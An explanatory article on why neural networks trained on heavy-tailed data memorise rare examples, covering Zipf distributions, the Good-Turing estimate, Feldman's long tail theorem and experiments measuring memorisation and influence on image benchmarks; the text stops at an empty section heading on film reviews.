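# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks trained on heavy-tailed data

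## What is heavy-tailed data, and what do memorising and generalising mean?

In heavy-tailed data, a few items are very common, and so many are rare that the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the whole. Text, photographs and the facts in an encyclopaedia all follow this pattern. A neural network that learns from such data gets thousands of examples of some things, one example of many others, and no examples of much else that exists in the world. Researchers disagree about what networks do with the single examples, and about whether simply storing them is a fault or a sensible way to learn.

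A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training data are the examples used to set the parameters. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "heron". The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels, and gradient descent reduces it by repeatedly making small changes to all the parameters. Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A network generalises when it behaves correctly on examples outside its training data.

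### Heavy tails in words, objects and facts

In a Zipf distribution, the standard example of a heavy tail, the item of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the hundredth appears one hundredth as often. The general form replaces 1/i with 1/i^α, where a larger α means a thinner tail. Zipf's law is the observation that word frequencies in natural text roughly follow such a curve. In the Brown Corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the words and "of", the second most common word, makes up just over 3.5%.

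Zipf's law often fits real texts only loosely. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts, and the best one passed a standard goodness-of-fit test on somewhat over 40% of them. For learning, the exact shape of the distribution matters less than how much of the probability belongs to rare items.

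Object frequencies in photographs are distributed much like word frequencies. *Toward Transformer-Based Object Detection* (2020) reports that the class frequencies of labelled objects come closer to Zipf's law as image collections grow, the largest containing 646 million objects. Some standard benchmarks keep this imbalance and others remove it. iNaturalist 2018, used in *Learning from Neighbors* (2024), has 437,500 photographs spread very unevenly over 8,142 species. *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017) contrasts naturally imbalanced data with ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image recognition, whose training images are divided about evenly among the classes.

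A dataset with classes of equal size can still have a heavy tail, because some kinds of example within a class are rare. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For example, "bird" covers many species, in close-up, in foliage or against the sky, and some of those combinations occur only once in a dataset. He adds that subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. This makes the tail of an image dataset hard to count directly.

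In Wikidata, a public database of statements about people, places and things, a few entities have many statements and the vast majority have few, according to *TailNLG* (2026). *LMEnt* (2025) sorts the entities in Wikipedia into head, torso and tail by how many links point to them, and the head contains 0.3% of the entities. The text that language models learn from is skewed in the same way. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports Zipf-like mention counts in the training text of the open model OLMo-2, even for the world's countries, which are a small and familiar set.

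### Fifty thousand draws from a Zipf distribution

Feldman's paper gives the example of a sample of 50,000 draws from 50,000 items with Zipf frequencies. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the item of rank i has probability 1/(11.4 × i) and an expected count of roughly 4,390/i. The top item should appear about 4,390 times, the tenth about 439 times, the item of rank 4,400 about once, and the last item 0.09 times on average.

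An expected count of one is no guarantee of appearing. An item with expected count λ stays out of the sample with probability close to e^(−λ), which is 37% when λ is 1 and 92% for the rarest item. Adding up these probabilities over all the ranks gives the composition of a typical sample:

| Times in the sample | Number of items | Share of the 50,000 draws | Chance that the next draw is one of them |
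| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37,300 | 0% | 17.0% |
| 1 | 8,500 | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 730 | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| 4 or more | 1,460 | 70.6% | 67.6% |

About 37,000 of the items never appear in the sample, and two thirds of those that do are singletons, items that appear exactly once. Singletons make up about 17% of the draws. The missing mass, the probability that the next draw is an item not in the sample, is also 17% (top row, last column).

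The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws. Statisticians have used it since I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on wartime work with Alan Turing. The two numbers agree because every draw comes from the same distribution, so any draw in the sample can stand in for the next one. If we remove one draw, its item is absent from the other 49,999 exactly when it is a singleton. The share of singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next draw is new. In symbols, the expected singleton share is Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1) and the expected missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)^n, where n is the number of draws and the sum runs over the probabilities p of all items. The same argument explains the diagonal pattern in the table, where the chance of drawing an item already seen once matches the share of draws that belong to pairs.

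None of this requires the distribution to be Zipf's, or even known. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) cites a proof that the estimate's bias after n draws is at most 1/n, and shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n. With 50,000 draws, that is a typical error of about a third of a percentage point. The missing mass also varies little from sample to sample. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with the same number of draws, the chance that it exceeds its average by a percentage point or more is under 1%.

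In a small sample, one observation can change the estimate noticeably. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) work through fifteen answers from a language model to one question. The answers have six distinct meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. A fourth meaning that occurred only once would have raised it to 27%.

The second row of the table shows that singletons are 17% of the sample but only 8% of what comes next, so an average singleton has a true frequency of about 0.47/n, less than half the 1/n that its one appearance suggests. Some singletons are moderately rare and others are extremely rare, but all happened to come up once, so we can't tell them apart from that one appearance. Feldman's theorem about the value of memorising depends on this ambiguity.

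### Label memorisation

Taking one example out and asking what changes is also how Feldman defines memorisation. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without i]

Here h is the resulting model, and the probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. The score is the model's accuracy on the example when it is in the training set, minus its accuracy when the example is left out. If 95 of 100 networks trained with a certain blurry photograph label it "heron", and 20 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score is above some fixed level such as 0.5.

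Suppose each item in the Zipf sample has one of ten labels, assigned at random, and the learner is a lookup table that stores the label of every item in the sample and guesses for the rest. A singleton has a memorisation score of 0.9, because the table is always right with it in the sample and right one time in ten without it. An item with two or more copies scores 0, since removing one leaves another. Singletons make up 17% of the sample, so the average score is about 0.15. The table makes no training errors, and its test error is about 15%, because 17% of test draws are items it hasn't seen and it guesses wrong on 90% of those. The generalisation gap therefore matches the average memorisation score. Feldman shows that the two are equal in expectation for any learner.

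Memorisation is not the same as overfitting, in which a closer fit to the training data makes a model worse on new data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) surveyed the competing definitions of memorisation in *SoK* and found several papers that measure it by the generalisation gap, a practice they rejected. The gap is an average, so it cannot identify which examples a model memorised, and memorising some examples raises accuracy on new ones. The lookup table has a gap of 15 points but has not overfitted, because the labels have no pattern to find and so no learner can beat its test error.

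Verbatim memorisation is a separate notion that applies to generative models, which produce text or images instead of choosing a label. It means that the model reproduces a stretch of its training text word for word. A network can memorise a photograph's label without being able to redraw the photograph. Conversely, a model might reproduce a passage that occurs a thousand times in its training text, yet each copy would score about zero on Feldman's measure because deleting any one of them would change nothing.

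Factual recall, the ability to produce a fact when asked, differs from label memorisation in much the same way. A language model's ability to name the capital of France doesn't depend on any single training sentence. Most people's birthdays are closer to singletons, because few documents mention the date and nothing else predicts it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A wrong answer like this doesn't show whether the model failed to encode the fact in its parameters or encoded it but failed to recall it.

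### The random-label experiment

The current debate about memorisation goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the label of every training image with a random one. The labels then had no connection to the images, so no network could do better than 10% on new images except by luck. They trained several standard networks on the randomly labelled data with the usual settings. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

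| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks fitted the meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. On ImageNet, with about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy with no retuning. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share scrambled, so the networks were learning the pattern that remained while also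 fitting the scrambled labels.

Why was this a problem? Classical learning theory explains good generalisation by limited capacity: a family of models too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels will, given enough data, have similar training and test errors. The random labels show that these networks are not inflexible in that sense. The same Inception network, under the same training algorithm, has a gap of 90 points in one case and 14 in the other, so any guarantee that looks only at the network and the algorithm has to allow for 90. The natural reply was that regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, keeps networks in check on real data. But switching it off cost Inception only about three points of test accuracy, from 89% to 86%, and most networks still fitted random labels with it on. (AlexNet with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, was an exception.)

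Theorists in 2016 hoped to find a measure by which trained networks count as simple, and the experiment ruled out every measure that ignores the data. A retrospective essay from about ten years later exaggerates this result in its title, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. Whether trained networks are simple in some other sense is still an open question. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review newer accounts in which gradient descent tends towards the simpler of the many parameter settings that fit the data. They know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to low test error. They also note that noise in real labels makes the old approach hopeless for networks that fit everything. If even the best possible model is wrong on 5% of cases, a network with zero training error has a test error at least 5 points higher, however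 much data it gets.

The average label has a Feldman memorisation score of about 0.90 in the scrambled data and 0.14 in the real data. With real images, the network can predict most labels from other examples, but it still has to memorise some. Feldman proposes that a model must memorise some labels to be accurate on heavy-tailed data.

### Three ways for deployment to differ from training

So far we have assumed that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Once a model is in use, inputs often come from a different distribution, and these are called out-of-distribution. The term covers at least three situations that place quite different demands on a model.

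The items may stay the same while their proportions change. In the Zipf example, if users ask about all 50,000 items equally often, three quarters of the questions concern items missing from the lookup table, and the same table's error rises from 15% to 67%. Milder shifts occur within ordinary benchmarks. For LVIS, a dataset of photographs with outlined objects, *LVIS* (2019) predicts that categories rare in training would make up about 15% of the categories in the 5,000-image validation set and 29% in the 20,000-image test set, because a larger set includes more of the rare categories. That difference alone could lower one detector's overall score by about 2%.

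Familiar items may also appear in unfamiliar combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates how common a pair of words is from how common each word is. It uses pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how often two words share an image caption relative to how often they would if they occurred independently. Its vocabulary, from a dataset of 400 million captioned images, has 21,718 words, each occurring more than 10,000 times. Those words can form about 236 million pairs. Many pairs are bound to be rare or absent even though both words are common, and a lookup table is useless for them. A model must instead have learned the parts separately and be able to combine them.

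The item may also be wholly new, such as a species nobody had photographed or an event from after the training data ends. This is easy to confuse with the missing mass, which comes from items that were already in the distribution but not in the sample. In the Zipf example, 17% of new draws are items that were not in the sample, even though the distribution hasn't changed, and the number of singletons in the sample gives a reasonable estimate of that share. If someone adds a 50,001st item after the sampling is over, the singletons can't be used to estimate how often it will come up.

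## Why might an accurate model have to memorise rare examples?

Feldman proposed that no learner can get close to the best possible accuracy on heavy-tailed data without memorising training labels. Networks have enough parameters to do this, but that alone doesn't explain why it would help them. Feldman's explanation, the long tail theory, starts from how little a learner can tell from a single example about how rare it is.

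Suppose a training set of n photographs contains exactly one heron in fog. If herons in fog make up about 1/n of the data, about one in every n future photographs will show another, and memorising the label improves accuracy on those. If they come up only once in a billion photographs, memorising the label is useless. Feldman calls the first kind of example "atypical" and the second an "outlier". A learner can't tell from one photograph which case it is in, so it can get the atypical kinds right only by memorising the labels of the outliers as well.

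### The theorem

The basic model has N items, each representing one subpopulation and having one correct label. Two independent random choices define a learning problem. The first selects a labelling rule from a distribution that is given to the learner. The second sets the frequencies by assigning each item a random number from a fixed list, called the prior, and dividing each number by the total so that they sum to 1. The learner may therefore be told that frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law without being told which items are common. It then receives n labelled draws.

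Write α for the frequency of an item. An item that has appeared ℓ times in the sample has an expected frequency of

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

The denominator is proportional to the chance that a random item appears exactly ℓ times, and the numerator weights that chance by the item's frequency. For singletons the formula becomes

τ1 = E[α² · (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α · (1 − α)^(n−1)]

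which is the chance that the next draw is a given item, if that item has appeared once. Feldman proves that

expected test error ≥ optimum + τ1 × (expected number of singletons the model fails to fit)

A model fails to fit a singleton when its answer for that example differs from the training label. The optimum is the lowest error any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data, and it is well above zero when many items are missing from the sample. The full theorem has similar terms for items that appear twice, three times and so on.

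The proof splits the test error into a part from items in the sample and a part from items outside it. A singleton contributes the chance that it comes up again times the chance that the model mislabels it. Labels and frequencies are chosen independently, so a singleton's label carries no information about its frequency, and every singleton has the same chance, τ1, of coming up again. Fitting the label reduces the singleton's contribution to zero. Leaving it unfitted can't improve the best available guess for any other item, so each unfitted singleton adds τ1 to the error with no offsetting gain. The bound holds for every sample as well as on average, and the optimal learner doesn't need to know the prior.

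### From τ1 to a seven-point loss

τ1 is the average frequency of a singleton. In the earlier example of 50,000 draws from 50,000 items with Zipf frequencies, about 8,500 singletons together account for 8.0% of future draws, so τ1 is 0.080/8,500, or about 0.47/n.

Each unfitted singleton therefore adds 0.47/50,000 to the error, or about one mistake in 106,000 test draws, but leaving all of them unfitted can add up to 8.0 percentage points. A learner that hasn't stored their labels can still guess. With ten equally likely labels it guesses right one time in ten, so its error rises by nine tenths of the 8.0, or 7.2 points. Feldman gives the increase as about 7%, on top of an optimal error of about 15%. With two labels, guesses are right half the time, and the increase is 4 points on top of an optimal error of 8.5%.

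### Why frequencies near 1/n matter

Ignoring singletons reduces accuracy only on items that appear exactly once in training and then come up again. For an item with expected count λ in n training examples, the chance of both is about λ²e^(−λ)/n, which is highest when λ is 2. The chance is very small when λ is above 10, because items that common rarely appear only once, and when λ is below 0.1, because items that rare are unlikely to come up again.

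One of Feldman's simplified priors has only two frequencies. For a sample of n = 1,000, there are 500 atypical items with a frequency of one in a thousand and 500,000 outliers with a frequency of one in a million. About 184 atypical items and 500 outliers then appear exactly once in the sample. Those 184 items make up 18% of future draws, while the 500 outliers make up 0.05%. A learner that knew the true frequencies could store only the 184 labels and lose almost no accuracy by skipping the rest. A learner that doesn't know them can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to store all 684 labels to avoid losing accuracy on the 18%.

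A large number of singletons doesn't by itself make memorising worthwhile, as an example without frequencies near 1/n shows. Suppose n is 50,000, half of the data comes from items with frequencies of at least 26/n, and the other half comes from items rarer than 1/(2n²), which is one in five billion. About half of the sample would then be singletons, far more than under Zipf's law. But by one of Feldman's lemmas, τ1 is at most 1/n², so ignoring every singleton would raise the error by at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points.

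A Zipf distribution has no such gap, because items with frequencies between f and 2f hold about the same share of the total probability for any f, about 6% in the 50,000-item example. If there are at least as many items as draws (n), items with frequencies near 1/n hold a substantial share of the probability.

Classical bounds on the generalisation gap do not capture the benefit of memorising rare examples because they assume nothing about frequencies. A bound that is valid for every distribution has to hold even when all the singletons are outliers, in which case memorising them does not improve accuracy. Feldman shows that anyone who used these standard bounds to choose how many labels to memorise would fit no singletons.

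### From fitting to memorising

The theorem is about fitting, and a model can fit a label without memorising it if it can predict the label from the other examples. But if networks trained without an example get it wrong 90% of the time, networks trained with it can fit it perfectly only if its memorisation score is 0.9.

Feldman uses this relation to calculate the effect of capping the score. The cap might come from regularisation, model compression or differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the result. In his example, which has ten classes, 5,000 items with Zipf frequencies and a cap of 0.5, the cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with 50,000 examples and about 3.5 with 10,000. If both samples are part of one dataset, as data from two groups of people might be, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy under the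 same cap.

### When the label is wrong

The argument so far assumes that every label is correct. To allow for mistakes, Feldman multiplies the added error from each unfitted singleton by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the observed label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative.

Suppose there are ten classes, and annotators replace one label in five with a random one of the ten. An observed label then has an 82% chance of being right and each alternative has a 2% chance, a margin of 0.8, so predicting the observed label is still the best policy. The learner also memorises the 18% of singleton labels that are wrong, and so makes mistakes on future examples of those items. In the Zipf example, guessing on the singletons would still lower accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 7.2 when the labels are clean.

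Memorising a wrong label on a common kind of example can only do harm. If a dataset contains hundreds of correctly labelled herons, the learner can tell that one labelled "truck" is a mistake. The theory therefore supports memorising wrong labels only when the learner has too little other evidence to recognise them as wrong. Feldman notes that in most benchmark datasets, wrong labels are few and mostly affect atypical examples.

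### Why fitting one photograph helps with others

Test photographs are almost never exact copies of training photographs, so classifying one particular training image correctly does almost nothing by itself to improve test accuracy. Feldman observes that we could change any classifier to misclassify exactly its training images without changing its test error. The theorem applies to real data only if fitting one example also changes the predictions for similar examples, a property he calls coupling.

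The coupling strength c is defined by training many models on the same data and comparing their predictions for one training point with their predictions for a random member of the same subpopulation. If the two distributions of predictions are identical, c is 1. More generally, the probabilities may differ by at most 1 − c. Each unfitted singleton then adds c × τ1 to the loss, so with c = 0.5 the guaranteed loss in the Zipf example drops from 7.2 points to 3.6.

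A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, has a coupling strength of 1 when subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by a wide margin, provided that different subpopulations are nearly uncorrelated. In his worked example, the proof uses on the order of n² dimensions for n examples, or about 2.5 billion dimensions for 50,000 examples. He has no proof for deep networks, but he observes that their last layer behaves somewhat like both kinds of classifier. A year later, Feldman and Zhang ran experiments to test whether real networks are coupled.

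### Memorising details that don't matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some problems an accurate model must store nearly everything about its singletons, the training examples that are the only ones of their kind. This includes details irrelevant to the answer, and is much more information than the few bits in a label.

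In one task, every example is a string of bits, and the learner has to name the subpopulation it comes from. Each subpopulation fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and coin flips set the rest separately for each example. Suppose each string has 10,000 positions and each subpopulation fixes 500 of them. Two members of the same subpopulation agree on those 500 and on about half of the other 9,500, or about 5,250 in total. Two unrelated examples agree on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. The learner can therefore recognise a new member of a subpopulation from one stored example by counting agreements.

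But the learner can't tell from one example which 500 positions matter. If it saves space by keeping a random quarter of the string, the expected surplus of agreements falls from 250 to about 62, while the standard deviation falls only from 50 to 25. The surplus is then 2.5 standard deviations instead of 5, and with thousands of subpopulations to choose from, false matches become common. The learner therefore has to keep most of the string, even though 95% of what it keeps is noise.

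Brown and colleagues measure memorisation as the number of bits that someone who already knows the full data distribution would learn about the sample by inspecting the model. They show that, with n examples, any learner close enough to the optimum must store on the order of n × d bits, a constant fraction of the dataset, whatever its algorithm or type of model. Their other main task is a simplified version of text prediction. Each subpopulation has a reference string, its training examples are beginnings of that string, and the model predicts the next bit. A test question can concern any position, so the learner has to keep almost all of what it was given.

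Brown and colleagues also tested whether the stored data could be extracted, which the proofs don't establish. They trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on synthetic data from the bit-string task, then searched for inputs that a classifier assigned to a chosen class with high probability. On average, they recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits. The synthetic data suited the purpose, but the training methods were ordinary.

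### More examples, less memorisation

The bound in Brown and colleagues depends on singletons, which are subpopulations with exactly one training example. If K subpopulations are equally common, about 37% of them are singletons after K draws. After somewhat more than K × ln K draws, almost none are, and the bound no longer requires any memorisation. The need to memorise probably does not disappear as soon as a subpopulation has a second example.

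In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how the need to memorise declines as the number of examples grows. Their learner gets k examples from one cluster in d dimensions and must tell new members of the cluster from background points. They set the difficulty so that one example is enough for 99% accuracy, then asked how many bits of information an accurate model must contain about the sample beyond what is true of the cluster itself. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

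| Type of cluster | Bits needed with k examples | Change from one example to five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian: points scattered around a centre | d/k | falls to a fifth |
| Boolean: every bit leans slightly towards a reference pattern | d/k up to about √d examples, then almost none | falls to a fifth |
| Sparse Boolean: a few fixed bits, the rest random (as in Brown and colleagues) | d/4^k | falls to 1/256 |

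In a Gaussian cluster, every coordinate contains a weak signal and a lot of noise. Averaging k examples cancels some of the noise, so fewer coordinates are enough, and an algorithm that averages the examples and keeps about d/k coordinates nearly matches the bound. In a sparse cluster, the learner can identify the relevant positions from far fewer examples. A position filled by coin flips has only a 1 in 16 chance of having the same value in all five examples, so the learner can soon discard most of the irrelevant positions.

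For a mixture of many clusters, Feldman and colleagues show that the memorisation requirements of the clusters add up, and that clusters with fewer examples contribute more. With K × ln K draws from K clusters, a typical Gaussian or Boolean cluster has about ln K examples and still requires roughly d/ln K bits, so the total remains close to the size of the whole dataset, apart from logarithmic factors. Memorisation therefore extends beyond clusters with a single example and decreases gradually as clusters become more frequent, at a rate that depends on the type of cluster. Nobody knows which type best describes photographs or text.

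### What if a rule predicts the rare label?

In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) point out that the long tail theory depends mainly on the assumption that an example from one subpopulation gives little or no information about the labels of the others. That is plausible for the names of bird species, since knowing what a heron is called doesn't help with naming a coot. It is false for much of language and arithmetic. If a regular verb occurs once in a corpus, its past tense follows from thousands of other verbs, though the past tense of an irregular verb like "smite" does not.

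The inequality holds whether or not a rule exists, because a model loses τ1 for each singleton it gets wrong. But a model that has learned the rule fits the regular cases with a memorisation score near zero, and has to memorise only the exceptions. Suppose that in the ten-class Zipf example a rule covers 90% of the rare items and the labels of the rest are random. The optimum error then drops from 15% to 1.5%, because the rule also covers most of the items missing from the sample. The loss from not memorising drops from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7.

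The learner must also be able to find the rule. Feldman gives the example of pseudorandom functions from cryptography, where a short program produces all the labels but no efficient algorithm can predict a new label from the old ones. For any practical learner, these labels are effectively random. Whether an example must be memorised therefore depends on the learner as well as the data, and a learner that finds more of the rules needs to memorise less of the same dataset.

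Brown and colleagues also assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for images or language. They believe, but haven't proved, that weaker results would hold without the assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner can't separate the two.

The theorem also assumes that the only evidence about an item's frequency is how often it has appeared. Real examples offer other clues. For instance, a photograph that is mostly static looks like the result of a camera fault. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise work on memorisation for grouping valid rare examples with noise and errors. They review several tests for telling them apart, including one that checks whether separately trained models disagree about an example, which is more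 common for outliers. To the extent that such tests work, a learner could skip some of the useless singletons with little loss of accuracy, but it would still have the same reason to memorise the atypical ones.

Memorisation is necessary only for near-optimal accuracy. Someone willing to lose the seven points can do without it. The theorem also gives only a lower bound on error, so it doesn't guarantee that a network that memorises everything will do well.

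### Harmless memorising and necessary memorising

The theory of benign overfitting is another attempt to explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly can do well on new data. Its main results concern models with far more parameters than training examples. Under certain conditions, such a model can fit even the noise in its training labels and still come close to the best possible test error.

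These results show that memorising can be harmless, but they don't show that it is needed. As Feldman points out, the same problems also have solutions that don't fit the noise and do at least as well. Overfitting is benign only if fitting a noisy example has almost no influence on predictions elsewhere, whereas in the long tail theory, fitting a singleton helps only because it influences the predictions for its neighbours.

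In *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues attribute the difference to theorists' assumptions about the data. Models of benign overfitting typically give each class a single noisy cluster. They add a small second cluster to one class, on the far side of the other class, to represent cases like negative film reviews full of positive phrases. No linear classifier can get all three clusters right, whatever the number of dimensions. If the odd reviews are a tenth of the negative class, a linear classifier's error stays at about 5% or more, while a classifier with a separate component for them can get close to zero. This shows a need for flexibility more than for memorisation, because learning a small cluster with a hundred examples doesn't depend on any one of them.

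Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bring the two theories closer together. Earlier models of benign overfitting predicted that overfitting abruptly becomes harmful once noise is strong enough relative to the common features, as it often is in long-tailed data, but large networks rarely show this harm. Xu and Chen attribute the failed prediction to the assumption that noise is the same in every class. If each class varies in its own way, part of the supposed noise is information about the class, and in their analysis a network that fits it classifies rare examples better.

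A model may also need to memorise when the data has no long tail. Cheng and colleagues studied linear regression with more parameters than examples and no rare subpopulations. When the noise in the training values has a small variance σ², the best predictor must have a training error on the order of σ⁴. With twice as many parameters as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, that error is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. Once the training error is well above that level, test error rises at least in proportion to it. Unlike Feldman, they define memorising as fitting the training data more closely than the noise level. This doesn't require a perfect fit, and the best predictor in this problem is ridge regression, which penalises large parameters and leaves a small training error.

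## Do real networks gain from memorising rare examples?

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for evidence that image classifiers benefit from memorising in the way the long tail theory describes. The theorem depends on a list of subpopulations and their frequencies, which no real dataset includes, so it can't be checked directly on photographs. But if the theory applies to photographs, memorised examples should contribute to test accuracy, and many test images should each depend on a single memorised training image that resembles them to be classified correctly.

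Checking for that dependence requires a second score, called influence. The influence of a training image on a test image is the network's accuracy on the test image when the training image is in the dataset, minus its accuracy when the training image is left out. Feldman's memorisation score is the influence of a training image on itself.

### Avoiding millions of training runs

The direct way to measure these scores is to leave out one example, retrain and compare. Because training is random, estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² networks. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about five million networks.

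Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was therefore in the training set of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that example estimates its score. Every network contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of networks needed no longer grows with the dataset. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their error bound implies a typical error of at most 0.05 for the ImageNet scores and 0.035 for the others.

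These scores differ slightly from Feldman's original ones. If two training photographs show the same unusual bird, and either is enough for a network to recognise it, both original scores are zero. In the 70% samples, the other photograph is missing 30% of the time, so each scores about 0.3. With three such photographs, each scores about 0.09. The method therefore detects some dependence on pairs of examples, but little on larger groups.

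### Test images that depend on one training image

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. The theory predicts that high-scoring images will include both useful and useless examples. Removing the images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

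Feldman and Zhang then searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
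| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images (89%) depended on only one training image. This matters because the theory's argument for memorising rests on singletons. The influence threshold probably inflates the percentage, though. If a test image depends on two interchangeable training images, each has an influence of at most about 0.3. With three, the maximum is 0.09, which is below the threshold.

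MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100, and handwritten digits vary much less than photographs. Few ways of writing a 7 occur only once in such a dataset, so a network has little to gain from memorising any one image.

The clearest result comes from CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the high-influence pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images therefore helped the network classify the test images that resembled them and almost no others, which is the coupling that Feldman's theory requires.

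### How much accuracy is at stake?

On ImageNet, removing memorised images lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing random ones. This comparison probably understates the value of the useful memorised images, because about a third of the images in a random set are also memorised, and the memorised set includes mislabelled images that the network may do better without. However, removing an image also removes its contribution to the general features the network learns, such as edges, textures and shapes, so not all of the 3.4-point drop from removing memorised images is due to memorisation.

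The influence scores give another rough estimate. If the 1,641 ImageNet pairs had an average influence of 0.25, they would account for about 0.8 points of test accuracy. Pairs with influence below the threshold could add to this. Memorisation therefore probably gives a modest benefit on ImageNet, smaller than the seven points in the Zipf example.

Near-duplicates account for part of the benefit. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-identical images or photographs taken together, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Memorisation improves accuracy on a test set that contains copies of training images, but it might not help as much in ordinary use. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs of training and test images looked very similar but did not come from the same set of photographs. However, pairs with higher influence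 contribute more accuracy, so near-duplicates probably explain a larger share of the 2.54 points than of the pairs.

The pairs are fairly stable. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 networks, about 82% of the pairs in each search also appeared in the other. Other network designs with similar accuracy memorised similar examples.

### Memorisation before the last layer

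Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a faster method. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then kept its earlier layers fixed and trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the data. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, which the last layer uses to assign a class. This method took a 720th of the training time, and it would give similar scores if memorisation took place mainly in the last layer.

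Retraining only the last layer produced just 38 examples with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when whole networks were retrained. The fixed layers had already learned from every image, including those left out when training the new last layers. They represented the unusual images much like ordinary members of their class, so a new last layer could classify them correctly without having seen them. Most of the memorisation was therefore in the representation. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* also reports that memorisation occurs mainly in a network's deeper layers, with little effect on the early ones.

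### Film reviews and sentence pairs

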